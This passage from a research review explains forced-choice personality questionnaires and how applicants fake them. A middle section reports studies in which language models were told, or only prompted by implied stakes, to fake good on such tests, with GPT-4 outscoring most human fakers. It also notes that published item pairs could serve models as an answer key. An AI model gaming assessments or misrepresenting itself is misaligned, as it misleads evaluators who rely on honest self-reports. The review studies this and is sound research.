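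where *μ* is the statement's general appeal, *θ* is the respondent's level on the trait it measures, and *λ* is how strongly that trait affects the appeal. For a reverse-keyed statement, *λ* is negative. The last term, *ε*, is random variation with variance *ψ*².

The respondent picks the statement with the higher utility, so the chance of picking statement 1 over statement 2 is the chance that *t*₁ − *t*₂ is above zero. If the random parts are independent and follow a bell curve, their difference does too, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. This gives

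P(1 over 2) = Φ[(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂ + *λ*₁*θ*₁ − *λ*₂*θ*₂) / √(*ψ*₁² + *ψ*₂²)]

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(0.5) is 69% and Φ(1.5) is 93%.

Suppose Ann is at 1.0 on conscientiousness and 0.5 on agreeableness, and Ben is at −0.5 and −1.0, on a scale where 0 is the population average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. All statements have the same general appeal, a *λ* of 1 or −1 and a variance of 0.5, so the divisor is 1. In the pair of chores and comforting, Ann picks chores with a probability of Φ(1.0 − 0.5), or 69%. Ben's probability is Φ(−0.5 + 1.0), also 69%. More pairs of this kind would not distinguish Ann from Ben, because the choices depend only on the difference between the two traits.

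A mixed-keyed pair solves the problem by combining a positively keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one. If the pair is "Comfort people who are upset" and "Make a mess of things", high agreeableness and high conscientiousness both make a person more likely to pick the first statement. The probability of picking it is therefore Φ of the *sum* of the two traits, which is Φ(1.5), or 93%, for Ann and Φ(−1.5), or 7%, for Ben.

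With enough pairs of both kinds, a researcher can calculate trait levels from the shares of choices. Ann's 69% implies a difference of 0.5 and her 93% implies a sum of 1.5, so her conscientiousness is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0 and her agreeableness is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The same calculation gives Ben's levels as −0.5 and −1.0.

Real statements differ in appeal and in how well they measure their trait, and respondents see each block only once. Software therefore first estimates these values for every statement from many people's choices. It then finds the trait levels that best explain all of each respondent's choices, while allowing for how common those levels are. Pairs with the same keying can help estimate a person's overall level if their *λ* values differ, but usually only a little.

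Forced-choice questionnaires measure traits less precisely than rating scales, because a choice between two statements carries less information than a rating from 1 to 5. Wetzel and Frick (2020), in *Comparing the validity of trait estimates from the multidimensional forced-choice format*, found that forced-choice scores were less reliable than rating-scale scores and less stable when people took the test again. Adding blocks improves precision but makes the test longer.

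### Mixed keying and desirability matching pull apart

The pairs that make Ann and Ben comparable are also the easiest to fake. Suppose Ben applies for a job, and "Comfort people who are upset" gets a bonus of 1 while "Make a mess of things" gets a penalty of 1. His probability of picking comforting rises from 7% to Φ(−1.5 + 2), or 69%. If the scoring program treats his choices as honest, it estimates a sum of 0.5 instead of −1.5. His scores rise from −0.5 to 0.5 on conscientiousness and from −1.0 to 0 on agreeableness, one standard deviation each. He couldn't raise both scores this way with pairs like chores and comforting, which only let him raise one trait relative to the other.

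In *Mixed Keying or Desirability Matching in the Construction of Forced Choice Measures*, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off with 60 statements about six traits. They grouped the statements into 20 triplets in four different ways, making four versions of the questionnaire. About 2,150 people answered one version honestly, then rated all the statements on a scale. Three months later, 1,177 of them answered again as if applying for their dream job.

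In the table, the desirability gap is the difference between the ratings of the best- and worst-sounding statements in a block, on a five-point scale, averaged over blocks. The last two columns are averages across the six traits, corrected for unreliability.

| Version | Mixed-keyed blocks | Desirability gap | Correlation with ratings, both honest | Rise when faking (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, closest matching | 3 of 20 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
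| Forced choice, close matching | 6 of 20 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Forced choice, loose matching | 13 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Forced choice, loosest matching | 12 of 20 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Rating scale | | | | 0.47 |

The forced-choice version with the most loosely matched statements was easier to fake than the rating scale. Li and colleagues suggest that putting a good and a bad statement side by side makes the contrast more obvious than reading them separately does. An employer who switches to forced choice without matching the statements could therefore make faking easier.

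The version with the closest matching resisted faking best, but its correlations between traits hardly resembled those from the rating scale, so it was less clear what it measured. Li and colleagues recommend a compromise, with mixed keys in no more than about 30% of blocks. In their data, scores on that version still rose by 0.37, only 0.10 less than on the rating scale. The compromise therefore lost more than half of the closest matching's protection against faking in exchange for sounder measurement.

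*Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* reports simulations in which the two formats gave increasingly similar information about traits as the number of items grew, provided the forced-choice blocks had mixed keys. The shared information includes social desirability. This can happen because, as in the example of Ben, enough mixed-keyed pairs reveal a person's overall level, which a general wish to look good also raises.

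Wetzel and colleagues think the conflict is less severe than this implies, because a reverse-keyed statement doesn't have to sound bad. All but one of their triplets mix keys, and raters still judged the statements to be about equally desirable. One triplet contains "I tend to be very particular about things", "I stay in the background" and "I have a vivid imagination". Staying in the background is reverse-keyed for extraversion, yet 33% of respondents ranked it first. Those respondents were answering honestly, so this doesn't show that applicants would do the same. It is probably also easier to write an inoffensive statement about introversion than about being unreliable at work.

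### How much inflation remains

The fairest comparisons of forced-choice and rating-scale questionnaires use the same traits and similar statements in both. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) pooled only studies that did this. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations and rating-scale scores by 0.75. On traits that were desirable in the situation, it raised them by 0.61 and 0.99. Forced choice thus removed a little under half of the inflation overall, and somewhat less on the desirable traits, which applicants had most reason to fake.

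Wetzel and colleagues' own experiment is one of the largest. They randomly assigned 1,867 people to one of three versions of a Big Five questionnaire: a rating scale, a set of 20 fully matched triplets, or the same set with an attractive statement replacing a neutral or unflattering one in seven triplets. Participants first answered honestly and later as applicants to a master's program in psychology, after reading a description of the ideal candidate that covered all five traits. The table shows how far scores moved in the approved direction (*d*).

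| Trait | Fully matched triplets | Seven unmatched triplets | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.38 |
| Extraversion | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Agreeableness | −0.09 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| **Average** | **0.37** | **0.67** | **1.06** |

Replacing just seven statements removed almost half of the protection against faking. The agreeableness result is the least certain, because the matched version measured that trait poorly even when people answered honestly.

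The researchers also asked experts to fill in the questionnaire as the ideal candidate would. On conscientiousness, the experts' profile was 3.06 standard deviations above the average honest score on the rating scale, but only 0.74 above it on the matched triplets. Participants, scored the same way, gained 1.62 and 0.47, somewhat over half of the possible gain in either format. Forced choice therefore mainly lowered the limit on how good anyone could look, and participants seem to have been about as skilled at approaching that limit as they were with ratings.

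Older experiments are less consistent. Wetzel and colleagues report that Christiansen, Burns and Montgomery (2005) asked people to imagine applying for a sales job. Participants' conscientiousness and extraversion scores rose by 0.40 and 0.47 on a forced-choice test, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 on a rating scale. Martínez and Salgado give quite different figures for the same paper, 0.26 for forced choice and 0.96 for the rating scale, possibly because it contains several studies. In both sets of figures, scores rose less on the forced-choice test.

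Heggestad, Morrison and colleagues (2006) compared forced choice with ratings in *Forced-choice assessments of personality for selection*. According to Wetzel and colleagues, faking raised scores on most traits less with forced choice, but it raised conscientiousness scores by a similar amount in both formats. When Heggestad and colleagues compared each person's honest and faked scores, forced choice preserved the participants' rank order no better than ratings did.

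Wetzel and colleagues found the same problem with order. Honest and faked scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.36 on the matched triplets, depending on the trait, and at 0.19 to 0.31 on the rating scale. We would expect such low correlations if many participants ignored their own traits when answering, as in the example of random picks. Li and colleagues found a better result for close matching, with a corrected correlation of 0.81 on their closest-matched version and 0.72 on the rating scale.

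The instructions may explain much of the difference. Li's participants chose their own dream jobs and raised their ratings by only 0.47, so their answers probably still reflected a good deal of their real personalities. Wetzel's participants all received the same detailed profile to imitate. Real applicants seem more like Li's participants, since they too vary in what they want and in how much they are willing to fake.

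### Why the average can hide faking

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores at low and high stakes, including real selection. The overall inflation was only 0.06, far lower than for rating scales. Taken at face value, this would mean that forced choice had almost solved the problem of faking.

But an average across all traits is a poor measure of faking when scores are ipsative. Suppose an applicant scores 10, 10 and 10 on the three-trait test described earlier when answering honestly, and 18, 8 and 4 when applying for a job. Conscientiousness has risen by 8 points, but the average change is zero, as it always is when the total is fixed, however much people fake. Cao and Drasgow did find more inflation on traits highly relevant to the job than on less relevant ones, as selective faking would produce.

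In *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021) compared honest and instructed-faking scores on 15 work-related traits. Scores rose by an average of 0.81 on rating scales and 0.28 on a commercial forced-choice test, but these averages conceal differences between traits. The researchers noticed that people taking the forced-choice test concentrated on five traits that looked useful at work: drive, cooperativeness, composure, ambition and mastery (an interest in learning). Their published figures for those five traits average 0.98 on the rating scales and 0.58 on the forced-choice test, compared with 0.72 and 0.14 for the other ten.

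An employer who scores only the attractive traits would therefore see about 40% less inflation, whereas the overall average suggests about 65% less. The 40% figure is slightly biased against forced choice, because the researchers chose the five traits after seeing the results. Still, the values behind it, 0.58 and 0.98, are very close to the 0.61 and 0.99 that Speer and colleagues found for desirable traits. Hausknecht's failed candidates were similarly selective when they retook their forced-choice test.

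As a practical defense against selective faking, Huber and colleagues propose adding traits that look relevant but don't count toward the result. Applicants who use their choices on these traits have fewer left for the ones that the employer scores.

*It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) examined how ipsativity relates to faking in 49 samples that had answered both formats. Scores on more ipsative tests shifted less when people faked, but those tests also measured the intended traits less well. Blocks of equally desirable statements tended to make scores more ipsative. Part of the apparent resistance to faking may therefore come from scores that can't all rise together, which would limit real differences between people as much as faked ones.

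A fixed total that hides inflation can't be the whole explanation, though. Cao and Drasgow found less inflation in studies with normative scoring, which doesn't fix the total. Wetzel and colleagues scored every version of their questionnaire normatively, and the matched triplets still showed much less inflation than the rating scale.

### Disagreements about scoring and samples

Comparisons between scoring methods depend heavily on how studies measured faking. Martínez and Salgado's meta-analysis reports in its abstract that faking raised conscientiousness scores by 0.49 with quasi-ipsative scoring and by 1.27 with ipsative scoring. These figures are corrected for unreliability and come only from experiments in which the same people answered honestly and then faked. The table also includes studies that compared different people.

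| Design | Quasi-ipsative | Ipsative |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, honest and faking | 0.49 | 1.27 |
| Different people, honest and faking | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Real applicants | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The order reverses in the last two rows, and the 1.27 rests on only 366 people in six samples. The evidence for the general conclusion that quasi-ipsative tests resist faking better is therefore weak, and Salgado helped develop one such test. In the same six samples, agreeableness *fell* by 0.63, which illustrates that a gain on one ipsative scale may bring a loss on another.

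Chawota and colleagues found that scoring with the Thurstonian model made scores less ipsative than adding up points did. It didn't fully remove the problem unless some blocks contained statements of unequal desirability, and applicants can fake that kind of block. Fisher, Robie and colleagues (2019) warn in *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures* that different ways of scoring the same choices may also differ in how well they predict job performance.

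Martínez and Salgado have their own objections to Cao and Drasgow's estimate of 0.06. More than 120,000 of the people in that meta-analysis came from one study of a military test. Those in the supposedly honest group took it alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them that it was only for research. They may have faked as much as the applicants, which would make the two groups look alike even if the test were easy to fake. Martínez and Salgado also report that Cao and Drasgow counted people twice if they answered under both conditions.

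Their figures for real applicants are less encouraging than their headline result. Before correction for unreliability, applicants scored 0.35 higher on conscientiousness on quasi-ipsative tests and, averaged over two earlier meta-analyses, 0.37 higher on rating scales, so forced choice made almost no difference on the trait employers probably care about most. It worked much better on emotional stability, where the figures were 0.05 and 0.34. These comparisons involve different applicants, jobs and questionnaires, so they are weaker evidence than the matched comparisons by Speer and colleagues, but they are a good reason not to assume that laboratory results hold for every trait in real hiring.

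### Matching for a particular job

Statements that sound equally good in general may not sound equally good to an employer. Most people admire both kindness and assertiveness, but someone applying to be a nurse will probably stress kindness, while someone applying to be a manager may stress assertiveness. Wetzel and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Pauls and Crost in which people faked very different profiles for these two jobs. If a questionnaire matched statements only on general desirability, many blocks would therefore still contain some statements that looked better for the job than others.

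Writing a new questionnaire for every job may not be necessary. In a 2010 study described by Wetzel and colleagues, Converse and colleagues collected desirability ratings for people in general, job applicants in general, real estate agents and police officers. They built a version of the test from each set of ratings and had people fake their answers as if applying for a police job. Scores rose more on the version matched for people in general than on the others. The versions matched for job applicants and real estate agents resisted faking about as well as the one matched for police officers. Raters apparently need to judge desirability with hiring in mind, but not the exact job.

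Closer matching also brings diminishing returns. Huber and colleagues' test allowed the desirability of paired statements to differ by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving this limit reduced the average rise only from 0.28 to 0.27. The remaining differences may have more to do with the job or with how the statements sound together.

Two statements with identical ratings can sound different side by side, so Li and colleagues recommend having people rate the statements again inside their finished blocks. Another check is to ask people which answer an ideal applicant would give. If they mostly agree, the block has an obvious right answer and needs changing. *Spotting the "Ideal" Personality Response* used this approach with 436 respondents, varying the job and how closely the statements were matched.

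In *Faking modeling for forced choice measures in personality assessment*, He, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the remaining faking when scoring responses. They added a faking component to the Thurstonian model, so that a choice can reflect either the respondent's traits or an attempt to look good. In simulations, the new model estimated trait levels more accurately than the ordinary one. It also reduced the effect of faking in a Big Five test with honest and faking groups. Real applicants are harder to model because nobody knows beforehand which of them are faking.

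Okada and colleagues cite the human evidence on forced choice in their case for trying the format on language models.

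## Forced-choice questionnaires given to language models

Researchers can tell a language model to make a good impression, as they do with laboratory participants, and then check whether making it choose between matched statements keeps its scores from rising. Okada and colleagues did this with nine models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models rated 60 statements and also chose between the same statements in pairs, so differences in wording can't explain the results.

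### Thirty pairs with almost no gap

The statements came from a public-domain IPIP questionnaire with 100 items. Okada and colleagues dropped two about voting, because voting depends on politics and eligibility as well as personality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement is for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated every statement 30 times in shuffled order, and each statement's desirability score was the average of its 60 ratings. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993.

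An optimization program then chose 30 pairs. The statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and each of the ten possible trait combinations had to occur three times. Within these limits, the program made the largest desirability gap as small as possible and then reduced the remaining gaps. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. The table gives five of the pairs, and the third has the largest gap of all 30.

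| First statement | Second statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | Remain calm under pressure (emotional stability) | 9.00 and 9.00 |
| Get chores done right away (conscientiousness) | Make friends easily (extraversion) | 8.07 and 8.07 |
| Believe that others have good intentions (agreeableness) | Can say things beautifully (openness) | 7.43 and 7.62 |
| Keep in the background (low extraversion) | Do not like poetry (low openness) | 4.70 and 4.63 |
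| Cut others to pieces (low agreeableness) | Dislike myself (low emotional stability) | 1.00 and 1.02 |

To check the models' ratings against human opinion, the researchers had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95. Even a correlation this high doesn't guarantee that the paired statements match as closely as the table suggests. The chosen statements' scores have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so a correlation of 0.95 leaves a typical error of about 0.9 points, five times the largest gap in any pair. People might therefore clearly prefer one statement in a pair that the models rated as equal. That would matter if an employer used the questionnaire, but it matters less when the respondents are models.

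### Fifty characters and two instructions

Each model answered as 50 invented characters. Okada and colleagues drew the characters' trait levels at random, with correlations between traits like those found in people, and described each level in a sentence of adjectives modified by words such as "extremely" or "a bit". They instructed the model to answer as the character would, either honestly or in a way that would present the respondent "in the best possible light".

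Each prompt contained one statement or one pair. Models rated single statements from 1 to 7. For pairs, 1 meant the left statement was much more accurate, 7 meant the right one was, and 4 meant they were about equally accurate. The experiment produced 81,000 answers from nine models, 50 characters, two instructions and 90 questions. The researchers scored the pairs with a Thurstonian model and the ratings with a comparable model for single statements.

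On the rating scale, all nine models shifted their scores on all five traits in the socially desirable direction when told to look good. The shifts were much smaller on the matched pairs, often close to zero, although some models still raised their scores noticeably.

Okada and colleagues classed an average shift of up to 0.2 as negligible, up to 0.5 as a reason for caution and anything larger as a reason to avoid the test. Most models shifted by more than 0.5 on the rating scale. Every model shifted less on the pairs, where the shift was usually below 0.5 and sometimes below 0.2. The models that shifted most on the ratings generally had the largest reductions on the pairs. Larger models did not consistently shift less in response to the instruction than smaller models from the same developer.

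A test that measured nothing could also show small shifts, so the researchers correlated the estimated trait levels with the levels they had assigned. The correlations were often higher with ratings, but most models reached at least 0.50 with pairs. The researchers consider 0.50 acceptable and 0.70 or more strong. At 0.50, the scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the assigned levels.

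### What the pairs cannot register

The published list of pairs suggests another reason why the shifts were so small. Okada and colleagues required at least 40% of the pairs to mix keys, because such pairs help recover a respondent's overall level, as the example of Ann and Ben showed. Twelve of the 30 pairs mix keys, but all twelve contain a neuroticism statement, and neuroticism is the one trait on which a low score is desirable. If the trait is reversed and scored as emotional stability, no mixed-keyed pairs are left, and all 30 pairs contain either two favorable statements or two unfavorable ones.

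Forced-choice pairs mainly show how a respondent's own traits compare with one another. If faking raises both traits in a pair equally, the change largely cancels out. A general wish to look good raises all five traits, as it did on the rating scale, so it has little effect on the answers to these pairs.

A forced-choice test could recover the assigned profiles well even if it gave no information about a character's overall level. Okada and colleagues created the characters using trait correlations that average 0.314 once neuroticism is reversed, so desirable traits tend to go together. If each trait has a variance of 1, a character's average across the five traits has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.314)/5, or 0.45. A test that perfectly measured how each trait compares with that average, but gave no information about the average itself, would capture the remaining 0.55 of the variance. Its scores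 would correlate with the assigned levels at √0.55, or 0.74, which is above the threshold for strong recovery.

An auditor can probably use the pairs to learn whether a model describes itself as more orderly than sociable. They are much weaker evidence that one model is more conscientious than another, which is what people usually want to know when they compare models. Adding pairs such as "Comfort people who are upset" and "Make a mess of things" would help with that comparison, but a model told to look good could fake them as easily as Ben did.

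Each model also gave twice as many ratings (60) as comparisons (30), which Okada and colleagues acknowledge may have put the comparison format at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is probably minor. Halving the length of a rating scale with a reliability of 0.90 lowers its reliability to about 0.82 and its highest possible correlation with the true levels from 0.95 to 0.90.

It would be more informative to test how well the assigned profiles can be recovered when models are told to fake. The researchers compared the two formats using recovery under honest instructions. If no answer looked better than another, a model told to fake might mark "about the same" for every pair, whichever character it was playing. The average shift could then stay near zero even though the differences between characters had vanished. If recovery was equally good under both instructions, the format did preserve the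 profiles.

### Six models ranking three statements

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats earlier but did not ask any model to fake. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, took a 120-item IPIP questionnaire. On the forced-choice version, each model ranked three statements at a time by how similar each one was to its "nature as an AI".

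The statements in each block were loosely matched on desirability. All six models rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 10, and the researchers took the median. They then assembled the blocks by hand, allowing gaps of up to two points. That is 22% of the scale's range, compared with about 2% for the largest gap in Okada and colleagues' pairs. In the human experiment on mixed keying, the two versions with average gaps of this size protected against faking little or no better than rating scales did. Two points was the maximum, though, so most blocks may have been more closely matched.

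Both formats gave broadly similar profiles, with high conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism and extraversion. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were almost tied on the rating scale, but most models ranked conscientiousness clearly higher when they had to choose. This is an advantage of the forced-choice format, because giving two traits the top rating doesn't show which is stronger.

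Extraversion scores were much lower on the forced-choice test than on the rating scale. Li, Shi and colleagues think the lower score is closer to what the models are really like, since a program has no need to socialize. A simpler explanation is the scoring. The statement ranked first earns one point, the second none and the third loses one, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. In a block of three favorable statements, the points in the approved direction always add up to zero. If a model ranks conscientiousness and agreeableness highest, another trait has to come last, even if the model would have rated it highly on its own.

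The researchers also report that the models answered the forced-choice test more consistently. Their consistency index ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 for forced choice and from 0.33 to 0.85 for ratings. But the index has a different meaning in each format:

- For forced choice, the researchers presented every block in all six possible orders and counted how often a model ranked two statements the same way. Random rankings would score about 0.66 on average, and always ranking the first-listed statement highest would score 0.50.
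- For ratings, the index compares positively keyed items with reverse-keyed ones after reversal. A model that marked the midpoint every time would score a perfect 1.00.

The rating index reveals acquiescence or its opposite. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.33, meaning its averages for the two kinds of item differed by 4.7 points out of a possible 6. It must have answered most statements near the same end of the scale, regardless of their content. Ranking makes this impossible, which is a good reason to use it with small models.

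The researchers varied the temperature setting only on the forced-choice test, so the experiment offers no comparison to support the further claim in the paper's abstract that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 gave stable scores at every setting, while several other models' scores became more erratic above 0.7.

Safety training causes a further problem because it can make a model refuse to respond to a statement about insulting people or give it a very low rating. When a model did not give a valid ranking, the researchers repeated the prompt until it did, which they admit may have affected the answers.

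### Looking good and looking right for a job

Okada and colleagues asked for a good impression without specifying on whom. An applicant usually knows what the job is, and a chatbot has the same information if the applicant pastes in the job advertisement. "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" have the same desirability score, but the first is the better answer for a records clerk and the second for a tour guide.

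Each combination of two of the five traits occurs in three of the 30 pairs. A pair has a better answer whenever it contains one trait that the respondent wants to raise and one that doesn't matter for the job, so a respondent who wants to raise *k* of the traits will find a better answer in 3*k*(5 − *k*) pairs.

| Traits the respondent wants to raise | Pairs with a better answer (of 30) |
|---|---|
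| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 12 |
| All 5 | 0 |

No pair helps a respondent look good on every trait at once. But a respondent who only wants to look conscientious can choose the diligent statement in seven pairs and reject the careless one in the other five pairs that measure the trait. One who also wants to look emotionally stable has to compromise only on the three pairs that combine the two traits. These choices make the respondent look worse on the remaining traits, but an employer who doesn't score those traits won't notice.

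This calculation treats the wanted traits as equally important and the rest as irrelevant. Real jobs are less clear-cut, but people behave roughly as it predicts, since their forced-choice scores rise more on traits that matter for the job. Models should know enough to do the same. In the study by Han, Song and colleagues, they could usually tell which trait a statement measures, and the best ones came close to a target score for a named trait. But the models rated statements one at a time, so the study doesn't show that they can match a whole target profile by choosing between paired statements.

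### Chatbots that answered for a described job

In an early experiment, Phillips and Robie (2023) gave four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper) two personality tests, one fairly easy for people to fake and one harder. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, identifies forced choice as the harder format to fake. It explains that the chatbots received a job description and a request for ideal answers, and that the students they were compared with had also been asked to fake.

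GPT-4 did best on both tests. On average it faked better than 99.6% of the students on the easier test and 91.8% on the harder one. If the students' scores followed a bell curve, GPT-4 was 2.65 standard deviations above the average student on the easier test and 1.39, about half as far, on the harder one. Most of the chatbots did at least as well as the students on the easier test but had more trouble with the harder one.

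These percentages compare GPT-4 with people who were also faking, so they don't measure how far its scores rose above an honest baseline. Because forced choice limits how good anyone can look, a chatbot could outscore nine students in ten after a fairly small rise if the students' scores rose even less.

Phillips and Robie then ran a second study using whole phrases. Hogrefe reports that respondents marked the phrases most and least like them, and that both people and models found this format particularly hard to fake. The models also did poorly on integrity, which Hogrefe attributes to their training data. The data may contain less about integrity than about conscientiousness. In the first study, answers fitted the job less closely when the researchers reset the model before each item, so that it had only its training to rely on. This suggests that its earlier success depended partly on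 information in the conversation.

A third study, *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), found less of an advantage for ChatGPT. Its two experiments each compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT on traits relevant to a job. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently outperform the adults. Working adults have probably applied for more jobs than students, so they may be harder to beat. The traits and the version of ChatGPT may also have mattered.

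### Whether the findings conflict

Okada and colleagues found that pairing equally attractive statements kept most models from raising their scores much. In another experiment, GPT-4 beat most students on a test meant to resist faking. Both results can be right because the experiments set different tasks. Okada and colleagues asked the models to make a good impression in general, which is the kind of faking that matched pairs were designed to block. The GPT-4 experiment described a job, which gives some of the equally attractive statements an advantage.

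Other differences could explain the contrast. Okada and colleagues matched their statements unusually closely. They also asked the model to stay in character, so a model playing a lazy person was told both to be lazy and to look good. GPT-4 had no character to maintain when it answered for the job. Okada and colleagues measured how much the answers changed between two instructions, while the GPT-4 study measured how the model ranked among human fakers.

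Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the 30 pairs and the 50 characters but replacing the general instruction with an advertisement for an office administrator. If the target explains the contrast, conscientiousness should rise clearly and extraversion or openness should fall. The researchers would have to report each trait separately, because gains and losses could cancel in an average. If conscientiousness hardly moved, close matching or the assigned characters would more likely explain the small shifts, and the format would be more useful in hiring than the calculation above suggests.

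### Implied stakes

For all of these forced-choice results, researchers either told the models to fake or gave them no reason to. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested the case in between, in which a prompt only implies that something depends on the answers. They measured Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. One prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Another didn't ask the model to look good but described a selection process at a psychological treatment center, where the answers would help determine the respondent's suitability.

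Most models lowered their scores on these unattractive traits when the prompt described the selection process. Machiavellianism and narcissism changed most consistently, psychopathy less so. The job setting generally produced larger changes than a court evaluation. Comparing answers with and without the selection process is close to the comparison between low and high stakes that the experiments by Salecha and colleagues lacked, and the results suggest that a model can shift its answers without an explicit instruction. The description alone could make professional, considerate answers more probable, so the shift is not evidence of a desire to get the job.

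Popa and colleagues also ran an experiment on faking bad, in which explicit instructions had a much stronger effect than the setting alone. People similarly fake more in laboratory studies than in real selection. If the same holds for faking good, the rating-scale shifts that Okada and colleagues measured are larger than those a realistic prompt would cause. Popa and colleagues' test used everyday scenarios rather than matched pairs, so their results don't show whether matching would have reduced the effect.

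### Published pairs

Respondents can still know a forced-choice test in advance, although the format changes how they can use that knowledge. The IPIP statements have been public for decades. Okada and colleagues have also published all 30 pairs, with the trait, scoring direction and desirability of each statement. Later models may train on that list, as earlier models may have trained on older questionnaires.

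A model aiming at a particular profile could use the list as a complete answer key. The list would be of little use to a model that was only trying to make a good impression, because neither statement in a pair looks better than the other. Researchers could run the optimization again to produce new pairs from the same 98 statements, but this would protect only against memorized pairs, because a model that can recognize conscientiousness in "Make plans and stick to them" will recognize it next to any other statement.

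## Faking indices and warnings

Employers who keep using a fakeable questionnaire can also look for signs of faking in the answers or warn applicants beforehand. A faking index is a score or statistic meant to flag respondents who are faking. Psychologists have invented many, and each rests on an assumption about what fakers do that honest people don't.

### How good an index has to be

Suppose that 20% of 1,000 applicants fake, and that an index flags 60% of the fakers and 10% of the honest applicants. It would flag 120 of the 200 fakers and 80 of the 800 honest applicants, so 40% of those flagged would be honest. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would wrongly reject 80 honest applicants and still let 80 fakers through.

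If *p* is the share of applicants who fake, *h* the share of fakers the index catches and *f* the share of honest people it flags, then

share of flagged people who are fakers = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table keeps the same index and changes only how common faking is.

| Applicants who fake | Fakers flagged (per 1,000) | Honest people flagged (per 1,000) | Fakers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
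| 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 30% | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| 40% | 240 | 60 | 80% |

Nobody knows what share of respondents fake. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) cites a review that estimates it at about 30%, give or take 10 points. According to Hogrefe, the same review found that 32% of respondents admitted exaggerating their good traits but only 15% admitted giving false answers, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as faking.

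The index in the example is also better than most. If its scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the average faker must score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average honest person for it to catch 60% of fakers while flagging 10% of honest people. If the gap were only 0.5 standard deviations, an index that flags 10% of honest people would catch just 22% of fakers. If 20% of applicants fake, about two-thirds of the people that index flags would be honest.

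### Claims of improbable virtue

The oldest kind of index is the lie scale, which many questionnaires call an impression management or social desirability scale. It counts claims that sound admirable but are probably untrue, such as "I never swear" or "When I hear people talking privately, I avoid listening". Psychologists assume that someone who makes many such claims is trying to impress.

Some people really do avoid listening, though. Röhner and colleagues report that these scales mostly measure real personality, including conscientiousness, agreeableness and self-control, and that direct tests have found no relation between scores on them and how much people fake. The honest people such an index flags are therefore likely to be unusually conscientious, and these are the people an employer would most want to hire.

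Röhner and colleagues reanalyzed data from 260 people who had faked an extraversion questionnaire. They used two machine-learning methods to predict each person's impression management score from how their answers to individual items had changed. The predictions mostly failed, so people with high and low scores seem to fake in much the same way. The methods predicted self-monitoring, the tendency to adapt one's behavior to the situation, better.

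Feeney's dissertation, *Assessing and Preventing Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, found more support for one version of the scale. It compared 12 faking indices by how well they distinguished people's answers in a job application from the same people's answers outside one, and applicants from a separate group of non-applicants. Communal impression management, which covers claims to be considerate and dutiful, was among the useful indices. The two findings are compatible, because scores on such a scale can rise when people apply for a job and still be a poor guide to which high scorers are lying.

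Lie scales also fail to detect faking by people who know about them. In the video coaching experiment described earlier, coached participants raised their trait scores a good deal but their impression management scores hardly at all.

### Why correcting scores can make them worse

Instead of rejecting people with high desirability scores, an employer could subtract points from their trait scores. The usual correction removes the part of the trait score that the desirability score predicts. If both are in standard deviations from the average and correlate at *r*, then

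corrected score = trait score − *r* × desirability score

The table applies this to four invented applicants, using a correlation of 0.4. The first column is the conscientiousness score each would get by answering honestly.

| Applicant | Honest score | Reported score | Desirability score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, honest and scrupulous | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Paul, honest | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
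| Dan, obvious faker | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Carl, coached faker | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The correction works perfectly for Dan. But it moves Nora below Paul, although both answered honestly and Nora is more conscientious. It does not reduce Carl's gain, and it ranks him first.

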